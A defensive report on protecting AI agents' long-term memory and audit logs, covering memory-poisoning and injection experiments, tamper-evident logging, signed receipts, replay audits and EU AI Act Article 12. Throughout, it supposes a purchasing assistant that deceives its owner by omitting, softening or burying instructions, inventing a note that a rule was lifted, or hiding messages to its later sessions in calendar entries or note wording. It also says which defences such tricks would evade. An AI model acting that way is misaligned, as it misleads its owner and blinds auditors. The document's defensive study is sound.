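The live tests spread the attack over two sessions. In the first, the agent summarized a vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it recalled only the summary and proposed an action. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Trials per defence | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
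| gpt-5.3-codex | 20 | 25% (11 to 47%) | 0% (0 to 16%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 20% (6 to 51%) | 0% (0 to 28%) |

A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the action under any defence. The results are encouraging, but the intervals in each row overlap, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

*MemLineage* also used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public test of agents that encounter hidden instructions. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex made the attacker's payment in one of the six. When a modified setup led the agent to trust whatever its tools returned, the attack succeeded in all six, with or without signatures. It succeeded in none with lineage and the gate.

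Blocking a payment doesn't complete the user's task. In the modified setup, the agent finished two of the six tasks when the gate only blocked payments, and four when the gate replaced the attacker's payee and amount with those from a trusted bill. But the benchmark's correct answers stood in for the trusted bill. A real firm would need a reliable source, such as invoices from its bank's software.

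Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, both far less than a call to a language model takes.

### A writer can omit the lineage too

The defence depends on correct attribution, and *MemLineage* includes tests in which attribution fails. If the agent saves a note without declaring the outside page as a parent, and hasn't just retrieved anything the software could automatically add as one, the note counts as trusted and the attack succeeds. The attack also succeeds when the judge gives the page a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30.

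A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on a note without parents. This closes the first gap, but it also blocks a genuine instruction that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again or the instruction is linked to a trusted parent.

The design assumes that nobody has tampered with the model and that an attacker can influence it only through text. It doesn't address an assistant that deceives its owner, and it would do little against three of the four options:

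- If the assistant leaves d3 out, there is no entry to which the software could attach a lineage.
- If it softens d3, the note's only parent is the owner's real instruction, so the note counts as trusted.
- If it buries d3 under harmless notes of its own, each of those can have a clean lineage.

The fourth option, a false d7, would fail if the assistant had taken the claim from an outside page and the software had recorded that page as a parent. If the assistant invented the claim and declared no parents, the default setting would accept it.

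Recording sources still helps with honest mistakes. In an end-to-end test by Zhan and colleagues, software that stored a label for each memory's source reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero, while the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Few memory systems record this much. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with the origin of stored information, but mostly through static logging that doesn't trace what each entry was derived from.

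### When is a preserved lie useful evidence?

Defenders of append-only memory can reply that a lie in the log is at least permanent. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee also covers lies, even if the client later conspires with the keeper to remove them.

This does help when the assistant makes up an excuse afterwards. Suppose it places the order with Supplier B on Wednesday and adds the false d7 on Thursday, claiming that the owner lifted the rule on Monday. The accountant received the signed root 03, which covers seven entries, on Wednesday evening, so the assistant can't move d7 ahead of the order, though it could in an ordinary file. If the owner denies having lifted the rule, the late entry looks like a cover-up. But an assistant that planned ahead would add the false entry on Tuesday, and the sequence of entries would then support the lie.

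A gap in the log can be evidence too. If the owner has a dated email containing the instruction and the signed log has no entry for it, the assistant can't claim to have recorded it at the time.

In each case somebody other than the assistant must hold evidence that the assistant can't alter.

| What the assistant did | Who can contradict it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Left out d3 | The owner | A dated copy of the instruction |
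| Softened d3 | The owner | The original wording |
| Added a false d7 | The owner | Proof that the rule still applied, such as a later message repeating it |
| Buried d3 | Whoever runs the search software | A record of what each search returned |

The owner's position is much weaker if they gave the instruction by telephone. They then have only their memory to set against a signed, time-stamped entry, and an outsider might well believe the entry. The proofs show only what the assistant wrote and when. People may trust a false note more in a tamper-evident log than in a text file.

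The person with the evidence also has to read the log. The certificates that Fina issued for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for months before Cloudflare acted on them. The owner of a small firm may not look at the assistant's notes until something goes wrong.

Exposure may deter an employee or supplier who fears the consequences, but it doesn't prevent an assistant's honest mistakes, because the assistant doesn't know it is making them.

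The preserved lie can keep misleading the assistant even after someone has withdrawn it. Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make decisions in nine scenarios, such as whether to approve a large transfer. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The two systems were Graphiti in its normal configuration and Mem0 with a setting that includes expired records, which it otherwise withholds.

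Checking the revoked policy's origin would not have helped, because the policy was the organization's own. Nor would checking the origin of a false d7 help if the assistant had signed it. If the owner discovers d7 and adds a tombstone, the search software has to apply the tombstone before the assistant reads anything. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which revoking contradicted entries kept an agent accurate after facts had changed. The firm should therefore keep d7 in the log for the accountant and remove it from the projection that the assistant reads.

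## What can constrain what gets written?

An assistant can leave d3 out of its log because it decides what to record. The application that runs the assistant can take over part of that decision. The owner's typed messages and the assistant's orders both pass through it, so it can save an exact copy of each before the model summarizes anything. An auditor can then compare the notes with the owner's original words and see whether the rule about Supplier B is missing or weakened.

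### Recording outside the model

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the program saves an event with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic checks that ran, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the approver's identity and the time
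- the command that actually ran
- the result
- the documents and earlier results the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software involved
- for delegated work, the agent that asked for it and the authority it passed on

If nobody asked the owner before the order in d6, the event for that order would show no approval. The assistant could not cover this up by writing a misleading note, because it does not write the event. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

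The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, which held 100 events in the main tests. It then combines the root of each batch, M(t), with the value for the batch before:

R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1))

It publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records.

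Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Adding the Merkle tree fixed this. Only the published values exposed a second, forked version of the log. Recording took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The team estimated that publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of these tests used simulated activity, and the real agent sessions contained only 38 events.

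A small firm that trusts its accountant can email her the latest value instead of using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between organizations that never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The firm and Supplier B could end up in such a dispute.

The recorder does not guarantee a complete log. If the assistant can place an order through a web page that the recorder doesn't cover, the log will omit that order. Someone who controls the recorder could also drop an event before its batch closes, and the log would show no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not yet built, a version that runs in protected hardware, which would sign a statement of which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the firm had not switched the recorder off or replaced it.

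Agent Flight Recorder also records only tool calls, so it would not log a chat message from the owner as a separate event. ESAA-Conversational records the conversation but not the tool calls. The firm would need to record both.

Even with a complete record, the assistant can't reread everything before each order, so something has to select what it reads. If a model picks out the important parts, it can leave out d3, although the original message can still be found in the record.

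Separate fields make records easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated investigations, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the matching field returned just that one. The accountant could likewise list every order without an approval. She would still need to know about d3 to see which of those orders broke a rule, and d3 has no field of its own because it is a sentence in a chat.

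### Proof that a step took place

An attacker can mislead an assistant with a note that contains no instruction. "The owner has already approved this order" looks like an ordinary memory, but an assistant that believes it will skip the approval. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, propose checking such claims against a second log, writable only by the code that carries out actions.

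1. A developer programs a required step, such as "confirm with the owner", that must come before an order.
2. When the owner confirms an order, the code adds an event that names the step and the order. It seals the event with a secret key and links it to the previous one.
3. If the assistant proposes to skip the step, the software verifies the chain and searches for an event with the same step and the same order.
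4. If it finds none, it asks the owner, whatever the assistant's notes claim.

In Rahman and Kim's three test scenarios, the agent had to confirm a purchase with the user, add a medical record, or answer a question. They compared their method with SENTINEL, an earlier defence that looks for suspicious wording, and had the attacker rephrase the false notes to avoid that wording. The table shows how many of 300 attacks succeeded.

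| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | Proof-of-execution memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 | 297 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 | 133 | 0 |

Signing the notes did not help either, because the attacker controlled a component that was allowed to sign. Repeating the safety step every time stopped all the attacks, but it also made the agent repeat steps it had already completed. Proof-of-execution memory always let an agent skip a step that had really taken place. With 1,000 events in the log, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time for one model call.

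The three models date from 2024, so the attack rates may not apply to current ones. The zeros should be more likely to apply, because the check doesn't depend on the wording of the notes or the model's judgement.

The false d7 in the purchasing example claims that the owner lifted the rule, not that the owner approved an order. Rahman and Kim tested similar notes claiming that a source was exempt from checking. Their software blocked those too, because it requires an event no matter what reason the agent has for skipping the step.

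The protection covers only the steps a developer programmed. If the owner mentioned the rule about Supplier B in a chat and nobody turned it into a required step, the software cannot enforce it. The event's subject also matters. If the event named Supplier B instead of a single order, one approval in March would cover every later order, because events in this design do not expire.

### Receipts held by the other party

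The owner can hold evidence of an instruction without relying on the assistant's software to preserve it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose operators don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and the sender and receiver each get a signed receipt for every message.

The toy rule for hash chains, which gave a value of 40 after d2, can show how this would work for d3. (The real hash also covers details such as the entry's number.)

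1. The owner's phone logs the instruction as sent, signs it and sends it to the assistant's software.
2. The software logs it as entry 3, which takes the chain from 40 to 89.
3. The software returns the previous value, 40, the entry's number, and a signature on 89.
4. The phone calculates 7 × 40 + 9 = 289, or 89, from the nine words it sent. The signature matches, so it keeps the receipt.

If the software had logged the softened version, "If convenient, ask the owner about Supplier B," the value would have been 88, and the phone would have rejected the receipt at once. If somebody later deletes d3, d4 becomes entry 3 and the value there becomes 7 × 40 + 5 = 285, or 85, which doesn't match the 89 that the owner still has a signature on.

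The software could also accept the message and return no receipt. In PeerReview, the phone would then report this to witnesses, which are other computers assigned to check the one running the software. The witnesses forward the message and demand an acknowledgement. Until one arrives, honest participants suspect the software, but they can't conclude that it misbehaved, because the network may only be slow. The owner would still know about the problem within minutes, rather than after an order has gone wrong.

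Receipts work for outgoing messages too. Supplier B would hold the assistant's signed statement that it had logged the order, which could expose the assistant if it left d6 out. This fails if Supplier B helps to hide the order. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that honest participants can't expose misbehaviour that only dishonest ones have seen.

The number of messages PeerReview needs to catch every instance of detectable misbehaviour grows with the square of the number of computers. This limited it to networks of hundreds, though a version that accepts a small chance of missing misbehaviour can grow much larger. An owner, an assistant and a dozen suppliers would be well within the limit.

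Receipts can't help with an instruction given by phone, or show whether a logged report is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Entry d5, about Supplier A's late deliveries, could be wrong in the same way. A receipt for d3 proves only that the software logged the message. The instruction may still be missing from the notes the assistant rereads. If the vendor issues no receipts, the owner can get part of the benefit by emailing standing instructions and keeping the sent copies.

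### Refusing notes without the right origin

Browsers made certificate authorities use public logs by refusing unlogged certificates. An assistant's software could similarly load notes only from the log, and place an order only if logged entries support it. A private note the assistant kept elsewhere would then be of little use.

This rule works well for permissions but badly for restrictions. Suppose the software accepts an order only if a logged entry allows that supplier. If the assistant leaves out d2, it can no longer order from Supplier A, but if it leaves out d3, a restriction, it gains freedom. The firm could avoid this by allowing no supplier by default, so that a missing entry would stop an order.

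The assistant must also be unable to write its own permissions. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes TMA-NM, a system that decides, when the software stores a note, what that note may do. A note from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, while a note by the assistant may only inform it. Material from outside, such as a web page, may not justify an action. The software sets these permissions according to the channel through which the text arrived, so a web page can't gain permission by describing itself as "verified by the bank".

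The label also passes to anything derived from the text. Louck identifies three ways to disguise an untrusted source:

- The agent summarizes the source in its own words.
- A trusted tool repeats the source's text.
- An attacker plants several documents that agree with each other.

*MemLineage* can lose track of a source when a model rates the source's influence as small. In TMA-NM, a summary of Supplier B's web page keeps the page's label even if the summary sounds harmless, and ten planted pages count for no more than one.

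Sometimes the assistant legitimately needs outside information, such as a supplier's new bank account. TMA-NM then requires confirmation from two independent trusted sources, or a fresh approval from the user. The approval works once, for one exact payment, so changing the payee or the amount invalidates it.

Louck tested TMA-NM and several other defences on eight models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each defence and the percentage of properly confirmed actions it allowed.

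| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with a disguised source | Confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the content for trust | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In a separate test with Mem0 as the memory store, attacks succeeded in 50% of sessions without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The results are strong, but Louck also wrote the test versions of the rival defences, so the 47% for lineage doesn't measure the published MemLineage software.

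Louck also used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model of the system. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions. In every state, untrusted material caused an action only after the required confirmation. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument, part of which no program has checked.

TMA-NM records its decisions in a tamper-evident hash chain. When Louck removed this log, the success rate of attacks stayed at zero and the agent completed as many tasks as before. Removing the origin labels returned the success rate of attacks to the undefended level. In this design, the labels prevent attacks and the log helps investigators afterwards.

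The labels have to be correct, and the trusted sources have to be independent. When Louck let an attacker control two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources stopped these attacks, but the firm would then have to confirm more legitimate payments by hand.

TMA-NM would probably not stop a d7 that the assistant had made up. Before an action, TMA-NM checks for values, such as a payee, that came from untrusted outside material. An invented d7 has no outside source, and it removes a rule instead of supplying a value. The firm would also need a rule that only an entry from the owner can lift a limit the owner set.

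The assistant may also leave information for its later sessions somewhere else. It could put "no approval needed" in a calendar entry, a file name or the comment field of an order form, and read it back a week later through an ordinary tool. If the software counts the calendar as a trusted tool, it might label the text as more trustworthy than it is. The firm should therefore trust only tools that the assistant can't write to. Even then, an assistant could in principle hide a message in the wording of permitted notes, much as MemMark hides an owner's mark.

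### Rerunning the writer

Besides collecting receipts, PeerReview's witnesses feed a computer's recorded inputs to a trusted copy of its program and compare the results with the log. Any difference shows that the computer did not follow the program. This kind of audit has to run the writer again, whereas the replay used to rebuild a memory's state reuses a model's saved responses. For the purchasing assistant, an auditor would give the same model the same conversation and check whether it writes the same notes.

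Haeberlen and colleagues require programs to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually don't meet this requirement, for two reasons. First, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random to make answers vary. An auditor can repeat the choices if the software records the seed, the number that starts its random-number generator.

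The second is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, does so again, and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips perform a model's additions in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests they are processing together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites studies in which the same prompt gave different outputs even with a fixed seed and with the random choice turned off.

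An honest assistant might write "Ask the owner before any order from Supplier B" in one run and "Check with the owner before buying from Supplier B" in the next. A strict comparison would report the difference in wording as tampering.

Recent work offers several ways around this, one of which is to control the equipment. *EigenAI* (2026) fixed the seed and used identical software on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips. All 10,000 runs matched exactly. An H100 and an older A100 produced small numerical differences, so the auditor needs the same type of chip.

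Another approach is to correct the variation as the model produces text. *LLM-42* (2026) lets a model generate tokens quickly, checks them in a second step before the user sees them, and rolls back if the two steps give different results.

*DiFR* (2025) accepts some variation and measures it by comparing each token with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. With the seed fixed, an honest provider's output can differ very little from that prediction. In tests, the method detected when a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. Within 300 tokens it scored above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A note such as d3 has only a dozen or so tokens, so an auditor would need many notes to detect a change this subtle. Text that an employee had typed in by hand should be detectable from far fewer tokens.

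The auditor also needs a copy of the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so the auditor would have to rely on the vendor, or on an evaluator with access, to rerun them.

Replay shows whether a particular model produced a note from particular inputs. This would catch a vendor that secretly used a cheaper model, or an employee who replaced d3 and claimed the assistant had written the replacement. It would not catch the model's own mistakes or attempts to deceive the owner. If the model left d3 out of its notes the first time, an exact rerun would leave it out again, and the audit would pass.

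Haeberlen and colleagues recognized a general form of this limit. Their system detects when a machine departs from its program, so behaviour that the program allows passes the audit even if it defeats the program's purpose. For an assistant's memory, a looser comparison may be more useful. The firm could have a different model read the recorded conversation, list the owner's instructions, and flag any that are missing from the notes. Both models may still overlook the same instruction, and a person would have to judge any disagreements between them.

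### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has a record-keeping rule, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
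- helping the provider monitor the system after its sale
- helping the organization that uses the system monitor its operation

For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't list the events to log, so the provider has to work out which ones serve these purposes. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that look for a face in a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

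Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require tamper-evident logs. It doesn't mention hashes or signatures, and unlike the SEC's rule for broker-dealers, it doesn't require a system to preserve the original version of a changed record. A provider could apparently comply with an ordinary log file that an administrator can edit, although other laws or contracts may require more.

The rule does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main date, which had been 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page gives the new dates:

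| Type of high-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system on the market before its date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date.

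An assistant that orders office supplies is probably not high-risk, since Legal 500 does not list purchasing as a high-risk use. If the firm used the same assistant to screen job applicants, Article 12 could apply.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual technical logs are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. These logs typically contain inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. According to the paper, many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. A log of tool calls would show that the assistant placed the order in d6. To judge whether it should have placed it, an investigator would also need to know who was responsible for approving orders from Supplier B, and whether the assistant had been told.
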